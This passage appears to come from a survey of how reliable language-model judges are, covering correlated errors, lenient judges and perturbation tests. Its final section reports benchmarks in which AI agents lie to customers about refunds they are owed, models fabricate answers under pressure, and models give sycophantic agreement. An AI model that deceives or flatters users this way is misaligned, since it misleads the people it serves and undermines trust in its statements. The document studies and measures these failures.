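If the judge makes no mistakes, the true averages are 1.90 for X and 1.92 for Y. If it gives a 1 to one in five answers that deserve a 2, the true averages are 2.025 for X and 1.99 for Y, and the ranking reverses. The judge's scores are the same in both cases. Vossler and colleagues therefore state such assumptions as prior probabilities and check how much the ranking depends on them.

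### How independent are real judges?

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured error correlations among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the MNLI and SNLI datasets, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On the third dataset, AlphaNLI, they chose between two hypotheses. Each test used 1,000 items, and the right answer was the majority vote of 100 human annotators.

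Kohli converts the average error correlation φ into an effective number of votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

With nine judges and φ = 0.391, this is 9/4.13, or about 2.2. Adding judges can't raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6, unless the new judges lower the average correlation.

Two other papers find a similar loss of independent information. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses judges to check labels for e-commerce data, 21 combinations of models and prompts provide little more independent information than Kohli's nine. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds the loss among ten open-weight judges, whose parameters anyone can download.

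| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, SNLI | 9 | 0.35 | 2.4 |
| Kohli, AlphaNLI | 9 | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | about 0.2 | 3.5 |

(The last correlation follows from the number of effective votes by Kohli's formula.)

Agreement among judges is therefore weaker evidence of a correct label than it seems. On MNLI, all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same label to 319 items, and that label was right for 90.9% of them. If judges this accurate made errors independently, their unanimous labels would almost always be right. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item.

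Some of these shared errors may come from the answer key. A third of the items were those on which the human annotators disagreed most. If annotators split 52 to 48 on an item, nine judges that choose the minority label count as sharing an error. But "contradiction" accounted for 51% of the wrong labels on the items that every judge missed, although it was the right label for only 16.5% of all items. This suggests that the judges share a tendency to choose that label too often.

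Kohli also compared the panel's majority vote with its best member. The panel scored 72.0% on MNLI and the best judge 71.8%, while on SNLI the panel scored 77.7% and the best judge 84.2%. This comparison slightly favors the single judge, because a user without labels doesn't know which judge is best. A judge picked at random would score 67.5% on MNLI on average, which is lower than the panel's score. In *SynthAVE*, the panel beat every individual judge. In Kohli's tests, combining votes with the Dawid–Skene method or weighting them by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and what independent judges would have achieved.

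Choosing more varied judges somewhat reduces the errors they share. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so a judge from a new family adds more independent evidence than a new prompt does. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed doesn't eliminate shared errors.

Asking one model repeatedly is the least useful option. Yang and colleagues measured error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts from Qwen3 models on LLMBar, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Qwen3-1.7B scored 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. SAGE's panels of strong models also made only small gains, which fits the same pattern.

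### Weighting judges by their consistency

A jury can still improve if it gives less weight to its noisier members. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, propose a way to learn these weights without labels. Their method, BT-σ, extends the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer i a quality score sᵢ and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer beats the other. BT-σ adds a parameter σₖ for each judge k:

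P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/σₖ))

A judge with a small σ separates good answers from bad ones sharply. If σ is very large, the judge's probabilities stay near 50%. The method finds the quality scores and the values of σ that best fit all the judges' preferences together.

Qian and colleagues tested eight open models with roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters on SummEval, which has 16 summaries for each of 100 news articles. They measured the rank correlation between the models' scores and human scores, averaged over coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

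| Method | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Average of all judges' probabilities | 0.452 |
| Bradley–Terry, equal weights | 0.494 |
| BT-σ | 0.505 |
| Best single judge (Gemma-2-9B), Bradley–Terry | 0.504 |

BT-σ matched the best judge without requiring anyone to identify that judge first. This is useful, but most of the improvement over simple averaging came from the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

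The learned weights could also help choose a single judge. On SummEval, 1/σ had a correlation of 0.72 with how well each judge matched human scores and 0.90 with how free its preferences were from cycles. On Topical-Chat, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.93. So σ seems to reflect a judge's coherence more closely than its accuracy. It also depends on confidence, since a judge that expressed the same preferences with more extreme probabilities would get a smaller σ.

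Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for longer answers may persist in the ranking if most judges share it. Without ground truth, we can't tell when a consistent majority is biased and the minority is correct.

### Which hidden factor is quality?

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to model such shared preferences directly. It assumes that scores depend on both true quality and confounders, which are hidden influences such as length or style that affect several judges at once. The method uses how the judges' scores vary together to separate links between particular judges from variation that many judges share. It then splits the shared variation into factors, picks one to represent quality, and weights the judges by how strongly their scores respond to it. Across 12 benchmarks, this reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining scores.

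The mathematics can separate the factors under certain conditions, but it doesn't identify which one is quality. For continuous scores, Zhao and colleagues choose the factor that explains the most shared variation, arguing that confounders are usually weaker or affect only some judges. If length influenced every judge more than quality did, the method would mistake length for quality and favour the judges whose scores depend on it most. For doubtful cases, they suggest instead using a small set of human ratings or choosing the factor spread most evenly over the judges. The second option would not help if length raised every judge's scores equally.

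A bias is easier to isolate when an experiment can reverse it. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, use this idea for position bias. Their model gives each pair of answers a true preference θ and each judge a position bias β. Let ℓ be the log-odds of preferring A, that is, the logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B. Then

ℓ with A shown first = 2θ + 2β

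ℓ with B shown first = 2θ − 2β

If the two values are 3 and −1, adding them gives θ = 0.5 and subtracting them gives β = 1. The judge prefers A, but its bias towards the first answer is twice as strong. A preference for longer answers, which swapping the order can't reveal, would be included in θ and counted as quality. The only bias of language-model judges that the main model covers is position bias.

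For human raters, BayesJudge estimates a table of how often each person reports A, B or a tie when the latent verdict is A, B or a tie. It starts from the assumption that people are more likely to report the latent verdict than any particular alternative. On SummEval, Zhang and colleagues tested it with three experts, five crowdworkers and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They hid one person's labels on the test items and predicted them from the rest, with these results:

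| Evidence used | Accuracy for experts | Accuracy for crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Other people only | 43.7% | 68.9% |
| Language model only | 59.5% | 39.2% |
| Both | 65.3% | 42.3% |

Adding the language model brought the estimates closer to the experts and further from the crowd. The latent verdict thus depends on who is on the panel, so it is not simply the truth. Someone who trusts the experts would call the change an improvement, but that trust is not based on the model.

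### Judges that accept almost everything

Shared leniency is a particularly damaging error because it leaves little disagreement to analyse. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged whether the feedback from all 14 was valid. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models.

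Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. Overall accuracy hides this bias because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepted everything would have been right about 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

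A majority vote of the 14 judges caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues caught 30.9% by rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges rejected it, and this rule still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. They needed the human labels to find that four was the best threshold. No threshold could have caught all the invalid feedback, because all 14 judges accepted the same invalid items in more than a quarter of cases.

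Their other remedy estimates how lenient each judge is. If a share g of a model's feedback is valid, and a judge accepts a share p of valid feedback and catches a share c of invalid feedback, then

share accepted = g × p + (1 − g) × (1 − c)

With g = 0.925, p = 0.96 and c = 0.25, the judge accepts 94.4% of the feedback. A perfect judge would accept the same share from a model whose feedback was 94.4% valid. Comparing 14 judges on 14 models doesn't remove this ambiguity, because the share each judge accepts is a linear function of g. One can therefore stretch or shift all the values of g together and adjust p and c to compensate.

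Human labels fix the scale. Jain and colleagues fitted the equation to all the acceptance rates and measured the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback. Without labels, this error was 15.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for a majority vote on cleaned-up data. Labels for one model's feedback reduced it to about 2.8 points, the error of the four-vote rule. With labels for five models, the average error on the sixth was 1.2 points.

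This correction assumes that a judge is equally lenient towards every model. Suppose a new model makes subtler mistakes, and the judge in the example catches only 10% of them instead of 25%. The judge would accept 95.6% of the feedback, and the equation would give a valid share of about 98%, although the true figure is still 92.5%.

Labelling some of the new model's own outputs avoids this transfer. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines a small human-labelled sample with many outputs that only the judge has labelled. The human labels set bounds on the judge's error rates. For example, if the judge caught 16 of 20 known failures, its true catch rate probably lies between about 0.67 and 0.87. The method then estimates the model's failure rate from all the data while keeping the judge's error rates within these bounds.

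The bounds can introduce a small bias, but they make the estimate vary less when labels are scarce. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with existing methods. Setting separate bounds for outputs with higher and lower judge confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%.

When failures are rare, false alarms matter more than missed failures. Shen and colleagues' analysis implies that if 5% of outputs are failures, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate shifts the estimate 19 times as much as an equal error in the assumed catch rate. Measuring false alarms requires acceptable outputs, which make up most of a random sample when failures are rare.

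## Do judges ignore irrelevant changes and notice relevant ones?

A judge that accepts almost every answer is consistent with itself and agrees with other lenient judges, so repeating its judgments or comparing them with those of other lenient judges won't reveal the problem. Deliberately making an answer worse can reveal it, because a good judge's score should then fall. A judge should also keep its score when an edit changes nothing that matters. These two requirements apply to text what MetaQuantus requires of explanation metrics, where they are called reactivity and noise resilience, respectively.

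### From photographs to sentences

A rewrite that keeps the judged property, such as turning a paragraph into a list when the judge is checking facts, corresponds to faint noise on a photograph, so the verdict should stay the same. An edit that changes the property, such as replacing a correct date with a wrong one, corresponds to heavy noise and should make the verdict worse.

Testing judges differs from testing explanation metrics mainly in how the tester knows which changes are minor. MetaQuantus runs the classifier and calls a perturbation minor if the label stays the same. Text has no such check, so a person or another model must decide whether a rewrite preserved the property being judged, and may be wrong. The expected result, however, is easier to justify for judges. Scrambling a network doesn't necessarily make its explanations less faithful, but if an edit makes an answer less accurate,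 its accuracy score should fall.

Chen and colleagues define the two rates as follows:

S (noise resilience) = share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same

R (reactivity) = share of relevant edits after which the verdict changes

Suppose a judge scores how well a claim keeps to its evidence, and the evidence supports "The drug may reduce headaches in adults". The table shows how three edits should affect the score and how they would affect the scores given by three useless judges.

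| | Same claim in more words | "may reduce" becomes "reduces" | "adults" becomes "adults and children" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response | Same | Lower | Lower |
| Judge with a constant score | Same | Same | Same |
| Judge with random scores | Random | Random | Random |
| Judge that prefers longer text | Higher | Lower | Higher |

The constant judge passes any test that uses only harmless edits. The random judge changes its score just as often after harmless edits as after relevant ones. The judge that prefers longer text reacts to all three edits, and it gets the second one right only because deleting "may" shortens the sentence. Its R is 1 because R counts changes in either direction. Its S is 0 here, but if every harmless edit kept the length the same, its S would be 1 and the judge would look perfect.

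Averaging S and R would hide these differences, as averaging did in MetaQuantus, so Chen and colleagues always report the two rates together.

### Who certifies an edit?

Whether an edit is harmless depends on what the judge is supposed to measure. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, point out that adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision but may raise one for coverage. Likewise, formatting is irrelevant to whether a summary matches its source but relevant to whether it looks professional. Their system has a language model design separate tests for each judge, and then asks three questions about each test:

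- Does the planned edit, with its expected effect, suit the judge's criterion? (A)
- Does the edited text contain the planned edit? (Z)
- Does the expected effect apply to this particular text? (I)

A test is valid only if all three answers are yes, so

P(valid) = P(A) × P(Z | A) × P(I | A, Z)

If each factor were 0.9, only 73% of the tests would be valid, and some of the judge's apparent failures would be due to invalid tests.

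Ludwick and Hsiao use a panel of language models to answer these questions. Models used this way can be too strict. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) checked two model judges against crowd workers' labels on 529 reviews edited to change the reviewer's opinion of the food or the service. The models rejected 84% of the failed edits. Of the edits they accepted, 94% were correct, compared with 83% of the whole set. But they also rejected half of the correct edits, partly for awkward wording or other changes of meaning that the human labels didn't cover. If the correct edits they accepted are the ones models detect most easily, a test built from them will be too easy for other models.

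People can certify the edits instead. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six graduate students compared 500 pairs of answers to check that edits to length and tone had left the quality unchanged. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro check edits and then let people correct them. The reviewers found nothing to correct on three of the four benchmarks. The fourth contains transcripts of AI agents at work, which a model had edited so that the agent broke a rule. Reviewers had to change 14 of the 16 edited transcripts, mainly because the editing model's own safety restrictions had interfered with the editing.

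With the corrected transcripts, three of the four judges each recognised 14 of the 16 violations, while Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 11. Opus correctly accepted 15 of the 16 transcripts edited to comply with the rules. Sixteen examples are too few to rank the judges, but the gap between 11 and 15 suggests that Opus was lenient. Testing with harmless edits alone would not have revealed this.

### Claims that go further than their evidence

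Chen and colleagues tested whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They took sentences that matched their evidence and overstated them in one of two ways. Scope edits made the claim cover more, such as by changing "some" to "all" or extending a result to a new population. Strength edits kept the scope but stated the claim more firmly by removing a hedge such as "may", removing a condition, or adding a word such as "substantially". For comparison, they also made harmless edits to the formatting, formality or clause order.

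Language models from one family wrote the edits. A model from a second family checked that each edit kept the facts the same, changed only the intended aspect, and changed the length by no more than 10%. Three people then read each of the 478 pairs, without knowing which sentence was the original, and decided whether either sentence claimed more than the evidence supported. The automated judges came from other model families.

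The human step was essential. In an earlier version, an edit counted only if the checking model classified it as widening the claim, and the model rejected all 12 strength edits that had passed its other checks. It detected the change each time but classified it as unimportant. Keeping only the edits that a model recognises would have overstated how reactive the judges are.

On average, any two annotators agreed on 85% of pairs. The majority confirmed 246 of the 288 scope and strength edits, but only 96 of the 190 harmless edits survived. To lengthen sentences, the writing model had inserted phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. A filter removed most of these, but one annotator in three still thought that describing a thing more precisely changes what the sentence claims about it. Chen and colleagues dropped both types of edit that made sentences longer, so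 their S doesn't cover judges' preference for length, one of their best-known biases.

Some judges also change their verdicts more readily than others, so comparing them without adjustment would be unfair. Chen and colleagues therefore asked each judge for a grade and used a cut-off to convert the grades into verdicts. Moving the cut-off traded S against R, and they compared the judges at cut-offs that kept S at 0.90 or higher.

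| Judge | S | R | R for scope | R for strength | Same grade when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 | 0.41 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 | 0.68 |
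| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 | |

On average, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed them after only 31.9% of the relevant ones. They did respond to overreach, since they changed their verdicts almost six times as often after relevant edits as after harmless ones (5.5%). But a developer who tested them only with harmless edits would see the 94.5% and not learn that they miss about two thirds of the relevant edits.

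The most reactive judge, Haiku, was also the least repeatable. When it regraded the same sentence, it gave the same grade only 41% of the time. This noise can't explain much of its reactivity, because its verdicts changed after only 8.3% of the harmless edits. Choosing the most repeatable judge would have meant using Flash-Lite, which missed more of the relevant edits than Haiku did. Most of the seven judges are small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better.

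All seven judges noticed scope edits more often than strength edits, although the difference for Llama 4 Scout was tiny. The average gap was 12.1 points, with a range of 5.2 to 18.9 from resampling the sentences. Chen and colleagues had predicted a gap because widening a claim usually leaves a visible word such as "all", whereas removing a hedge does not. The results for individual edits only partly fit this explanation. As it would suggest, judges noticed only 21.0% of removed hedges, but they noticed 37.9% of removed conditions, a higher rate than for two of the four scope edits. They also noticed added words such as "substantially" only 23.5% of the time, even though these are visible.

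Two of the paper's broader claims need qualifying. Its abstract and conclusion report that asking a model to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite ways, but Chen and colleagues write elsewhere that they had not measured this. They also believed they were the first to measure judges' reactivity, but a few months earlier Dev and colleagues had included edits that reverse the correct verdict, and cited a 2024 benchmark, FBI, in which judges often missed deliberate reductions in quality. The paper's newer contribution is to measure both rates on the same judges, at similar levels of noise resilience, with people deciding which edits matter.

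### Labels that surface features can predict

Low reactivity could go unnoticed if judges can score well on benchmarks without assessing the intended property. To test whether this is possible, Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on public collections of labels. One predictor used only the length of the answers, another used counts of features such as punctuation marks, digits and hedging words, and a third used short strings of characters. None of them was given the evidence needed to check a claim.

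Given two answers, the predictors matched the label for 54.7% of pairs on RM-Bench, 62.4% on both versions of RewardBench, and 67.4% on MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes. Guessing would match 50%. (A fifth collection, HelpSteer2, rates answers individually, so it has no pairs to predict.)

RewardBench tries to prevent judges from succeeding by choosing the longer answer. As a result, the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of pairs. RM-Bench does better because it presents each pair at three levels of style, which makes style a poor guide to which answer is correct.

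Agreeing with 67% of MT-Bench's votes therefore does not show that a judge can recognise a better answer. The simple predictor's Cohen's kappa on MT-Bench was 0.35. The judges that Norman and colleagues tested did not score much higher, at 0.38 to 0.51, though the two studies may have selected pairs or handled ties differently.

These numbers show that surface features could produce such agreement, not that judges rely on them. The predictors learned from each collection's own labels, which judges normally don't do. They also transferred poorly in the only two cases where Chen and colleagues could test a predictor on another collection. And strings of characters can carry some meaning, so the third predictor has some access to content.

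### Identical answers

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges prefer one of two answers when both are identical or blank. Dark current is the small signal that a light sensor produces even in complete darkness. The only correct verdict is a tie, so the test needs no labels, and nobody has to certify an edit.

A judge that called everything a tie would pass, so the team also tested whether judges are useful. They set ten tasks with five required elements each and prepared answers containing from none to all five. An answer with everything in another answer plus one more element counts as better. Other pairs contained the same elements in different words. These are the results for three open models in the original version, from June 2026:

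| Judge | Preferred one of two identical or blank answers | Preferred one of two equally complete answers | Chose the answer with one more element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 100% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0% | 99% | at least 75% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0% | 26% | 94% |

Llama never called equally complete answers a tie, and in 97% of those pairs it picked the answer in the same position after the order was reversed. Its 67% result on identical or blank answers comes from 120 comparisons, but they provide less evidence than 120 different prompts would, because 80 of them repeated just two prompts, one with empty answers and one with answers made of spaces.

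The identical-answer test is easy to pass. Qwen 14B made no errors on it but almost always preferred one of two equally complete answers. A judge that always chose the longer answer would also pass, because identical answers have the same length.

The team then gave Qwen 32B a stricter instruction, to call a tie whenever the answers differed only in wording or style. The share of equally complete pairs in which it preferred one answer fell from 26% to 0%. But when one answer had one more element, it chose that answer only 50% of the time, down from 94%, and called a tie in the rest. In an expanded revision, Usami and colleagues withdrew their earlier conclusion that an instruction changes how large a difference a judge requires to prefer one answer, but not how well it can tell answers apart.

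The revision uses real chatbot answers from RewardBench 2. For each question, the judge compares the preferred answer with itself, and then with a rejected answer in both orders. To pass, a judge must have a false-preference rate below 5% and a success rate above 75%, after allowing for sampling error. With no false preferences on 102 questions, the upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/102) ≈ 0.029

so such a judge would pass the first test. The second test relies on the benchmark's labels and is therefore not label-free. The results were mixed:

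- Versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.6 passed the identical-answer test on 102 questions, but both missed the usefulness standard under a strict instruction.
- When the team tried newer models on the same questions, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss did not pass the identical-answer test under a neutral instruction.
- A model tested on 485 questions passed both tests overall. On questions that require following precise instructions, however, its success rate under the strict instruction was only 37.7%.
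- Devstral Small 2 put 211 of its 612 replies in a format the software did not accept, so the team drew no conclusion about its judgement.

In a separate experiment, the judges compared short computer programs. Each program accepted only a limited set of inputs, so the team could certify whether two programs were equivalent by running both on every input. All three models passed both tests.

Even here, an irrelevant addition could affect a judge's answers. The team showed the judges a third program and told them to compare only the first two. Under the neutral instruction, Qwen3.8 recognised equivalent programs in 100% of cases without the third program and in 86% with it. When one of the first two was faulty and the third was another correct program, it chose the correct one in 98% of cases, up from 92% without the third. This rise is not necessarily an error, because the third program could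 supply information even though it gave no verdict. The same additions had no effect on gpt-oss.

Usami and colleagues conclude that choosing a judge requires separate evidence that it gives usable output, doesn't invent differences, and notices real ones on the intended task. They advise against treating a pass as a guarantee that the judge is reliable. A judge that passes on average can still fail on the type of question a developer cares about, as the 37.7% result shows.

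### Thresholds and edits are settings too

The two-sided test has settings of its own, starting with how readily a judge should call a tie. Usami and colleagues propose to weigh each kind of error by its cost. If a share π of the pairs are equally good, and every reply is usable, the expected loss per comparison is

loss = π × c₁ × (false preferences) + (1 − π) × [c₂ × (wrong choices) + c₃ × (missed differences)]

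where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the costs. Suppose all costs are 1 and every unequal pair differs by one element. Qwen 32B's loss is then 0.258π + 0.06(1 − π) under the ordinary instruction and 0.5(1 − π) under the strict one. The strict instruction is better only if more than 63% of the pairs are equally good. A developer who doesn't know that share can't tell from the test results which instruction to use.

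Chen and colleagues made a similar choice when they set a floor of 0.90 for S. A floor of 0.80 would have allowed more cut-offs, and the average R would have been the same or higher. The average R of 0.319 therefore depends on how much instability the researchers would accept.

For numerical scores, the tester must also decide how large a change must be to count. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit with scores from 1 to 10 in which a one-point change after a harmless edit counts as no change, but any fall after a harmful edit counts as a success. A fall from 8 to 7 would be correct in both cases, so a judge that took one point off every edited answer would pass every test without distinguishing harmful edits from harmless ones. Using the same minimum change for both kinds of edit would prevent this.

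The results of their main experiment depend a lot on which model wrote the edits. Two models, Qwen 3.8 Max and Kimi K3, made the same types of edit for conversations from MT-Bench and math problems from GSM8K. Each cell gives the percentage with Qwen's edits, then with Kimi's.

| Test and judge | Accuracy | Verdict changed after harmless edits | Noticed harmful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.1 / 59.0 | 11.7 / 12.2 | 65.4 / 68.9 |
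| MT-Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.0 / 53.6 | 6.0 / 5.7 | 62.9 / 65.4 |
| MT-Bench, Gemma 3 4B | 51.2 / 49.6 | 2.8 / 2.4 | 47.4 / 53.0 |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.4 / 98.0 | 0.3 / 0.6 | 48.6 / 67.6 |
| GSM8K, GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.8 / 96.0 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 41.1 / 54.9 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 3 4B | 90.4 / 90.8 | 3.9 / 3.6 | 10.0 / 9.2 |

Changing the writer of the edits hardly affected the results for harmless edits, but it shifted those for harmful edits by 7.5 points on average and by 19 points for DeepSeek on GSM8K. Harmful edits can be obvious or subtle, so a reactivity score means little without a description of the edits. Comparing judges on the same edits is safer. Here the three judges ranked in the same order with either writer.

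On MT-Bench, a developer who looked only at harmless edits would have chosen Gemma, the least accurate judge. Using harmful edits, the developer would have chosen DeepSeek, the most accurate, on both tests. This is encouraging, but three judges would fall into the right order by chance one time in six, and one would expect Gemma to do worse because it is a small model. Hassell and colleagues caution that an audit without labels can't certify that a stable verdict is valid.

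Testers can edit the judge's instructions as well as the answers. In one audit of DeepSeek by Hassell and colleagues, listing the scoring criteria in a different order changed 15.9% of verdicts, compared with 4.0% when the same instructions were repeated. This baseline matters because some judges give inconsistent verdicts even when nothing changes. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that rewriting the rules without changing their meaning added about 1 percentage point to GPT-5.4-mini's baseline of 6.8%, but 7.6 points to Gemini Flash's baseline of 1.1%.

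The choice of edits can determine which judges rank highest. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 judges by how well they detect statements in a summary that its source doesn't support, and compared the ranking with one based on human labels. The rank correlation was 0.852 with their tailored tests, but 0.100 with the fixed set of edits in Dev and colleagues' software, run without human review. As with SAGE, a high correlation across a mixed group of judges doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked judge is the best. Ludwick and Hsiao also needed human labels to find out which set of tests to trust, and they made this comparison for only one of the five properties they tested.

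## Can these tests choose a judge for honesty or sycophancy?

A set of edits that ranks judges well on summaries may rank them badly on honesty or sycophancy. Before testing for either property, a developer has to decide exactly what the judges should detect. Comparing two answers from the same model reveals some dishonesty and flattery. In other cases, the verdict depends on an opinion about what good advice is.

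### Honesty and accuracy

For Ren and colleagues, a statement that contradicts the model's belief is a lie only if the model also intends someone to accept it as true. Accuracy compares the belief with the facts. For a question about the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, there are four possible cases:

| Model's belief | Model's statement | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Yes |
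| Canberra | Sydney | Yes | No |
| Sydney | Sydney | No | Yes |
| Sydney | Canberra | No | No |

A judge that only compared statements with an encyclopaedia would get the last two cases wrong and would tend to favour large models. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty.

The MASK Benchmark found it unreliable to have a judge decide directly whether a statement matched a belief. Its judge therefore only records which claim each answer commits to, and a program compares the tested model's answer under pressure with its neutral answers. The model answers the neutral question three times, plus two indirect questions if the claim can only be true or false.

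MASK's narrower approach doesn't count omissions or evasive answers as lies, so a model that dodged every question would get a perfect honesty score. It also relies on the scenario to assume an intention to mislead, without checking for one.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) extends the approach to conversations. In its benchmark, KnownLieBench, a model plays a customer-service agent whose employer prefers not to give customers what they are owed, such as a refund to their card. Before the conversation, the same model reads the policy and the customer's record and says whether the customer is entitled to the refund. The benchmark counts only the cases that the model answers correctly. If the agent later tells the customer that the policy doesn't allow the refund, it probably knows that this is false.

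The check covers only the entitlement, so an invented fee or deadline could still be an honest mistake. For fifteen models that had an incentive to deceive but no instruction to, the deception rate was 21.9%. It was 14.7% when counting only lies from conversations in which the agent never disclosed the owed option. Without the incentive, no model in the published comparison had a rate above 2.1%, which suggests that most of the other false claims weren't simple mistakes either.

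### Factual and social sycophancy

Suppose a model answers that 91 is not prime, but answers that it is when the user adds "I'm sure 91 is prime". This is factual sycophancy, and a tester can detect it without knowing whether 91 is prime, because the two prompts differ only in the user's opinion. Repeating the original question a few times shows how often the answer changes by chance. A changed answer is not always a fault, since a user's remark can contain real evidence.

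Social sycophancy concerns the user's feelings and self-image. *ELEPHANT* (2025), the benchmark by Cheng and colleagues that includes the park question, covers behaviour such as emotional validation, indirect language and accepting the user's framing of a problem. One part allows a comparison like the one with 91, because it gives the model the same moral conflict from each person's perspective. If the model tells both people they are in the right, its verdict depends on who is asking.

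The benchmark's other scorers rate each reply on its own and count more validation as more sycophancy. Comparing the reply with a second answer can't show how much validation is too much. Someone who has just lost a job may need comfort before advice, and calling validation "excessive" assumes a view about what that person should hear.

*FIGS* tested the three single-reply scorers on replies from GPT-5.6 Luna. In one comparison, the validation scorer flagged both replies and only the framing scorer told them apart. In another, replies written to minimise all three scores passed, but most failed a separate test in *FIGS* for an appropriate amount of validation. Training a model against the three scorers could therefore make it cold, although the standard of appropriate validation in *FIGS* is also a choice.

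Judges can also misread a reply. Cheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o sometimes labelled advice as emotionally validating just because it contained the words "be empathetic". A label-free test could catch this error by replacing the phrase with "try to see her side" and checking whether the verdict changes, since it should stay the same. Rewording would not reveal whether a judge's standard for validation is too strict or too lenient, because the judge would apply the same standard to both versions.

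### How benchmark builders check their judges

Builders of these benchmarks mostly compare judges with human labels. Cheng and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 113 examples to estimate agreement precisely enough. A sample that size measures average agreement well, but an occasional error like the one with "be empathetic" hardly affects the average.

*PersistBench* (2026) tests whether models misuse what they remember about a user, for example to flatter them. Its judges matched human labels about 78% of the time when deciding whether a response was a failure or acceptable. Agreement was closer for whole models. The correlation between people's ratings of a model and the rate of sycophancy failures the judge found in it was −0.88, so models that people rated higher tended to fail less often. A judge that is wrong about one answer in five can still rank models well if its errors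 affect all of them about equally, but not if one model's style causes most of the errors.

*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, had people check 73 responses, prioritizing those on which the judge's votes varied most. This finds doubtful verdicts efficiently but passes over responses that the judge gets wrong every time. The audit describes the result as a consistency check, not independent ground truth.

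The most useful data for choosing a judge come from KnownLieBench. Two annotators labelled 60 items, in two sets of 30, and settled their disagreements. Five candidate judges then graded every item three times. A judge had to reach a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.70 on both sets and have no more than 15% of the lies it reported rejected by people.

| Judge | Kappa, first set | Kappa, second set | Agreement with people | Labels that changed between runs | Passed |
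|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.841 | 0.923 | 95.0% | 0 | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.799 | 0.831 | 92.8% | 1 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.638 | 1.000 | 91.7% | 0 | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.601 | 0.974 | 89.4% | 3 | No |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.581 | 0.858 | 88.9% | 5 | No |

The benchmark's judge was chosen for its agreement with people. If it had been chosen for repeatability instead, the table shows that Haiku and Gemini would have tied for first place. Haiku had the highest agreement with people, and Gemini's was 3.3 percentage points lower. The rank correlation between repeatability and agreement with people is about 0.82.

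This is encouraging but weak evidence. There were only five judges, and a single changed label separates GPT-5.1 from the top. The human labels don't establish which judge is best either. GPT-5.1 had the second-highest kappa on the first set and the lowest on the second, and the rank correlation between the two sets is −0.1. The task was also unusually easy to check, because a written rule determined what each customer was owed. Repeatability might predict much less about how well a judge detects flattery.

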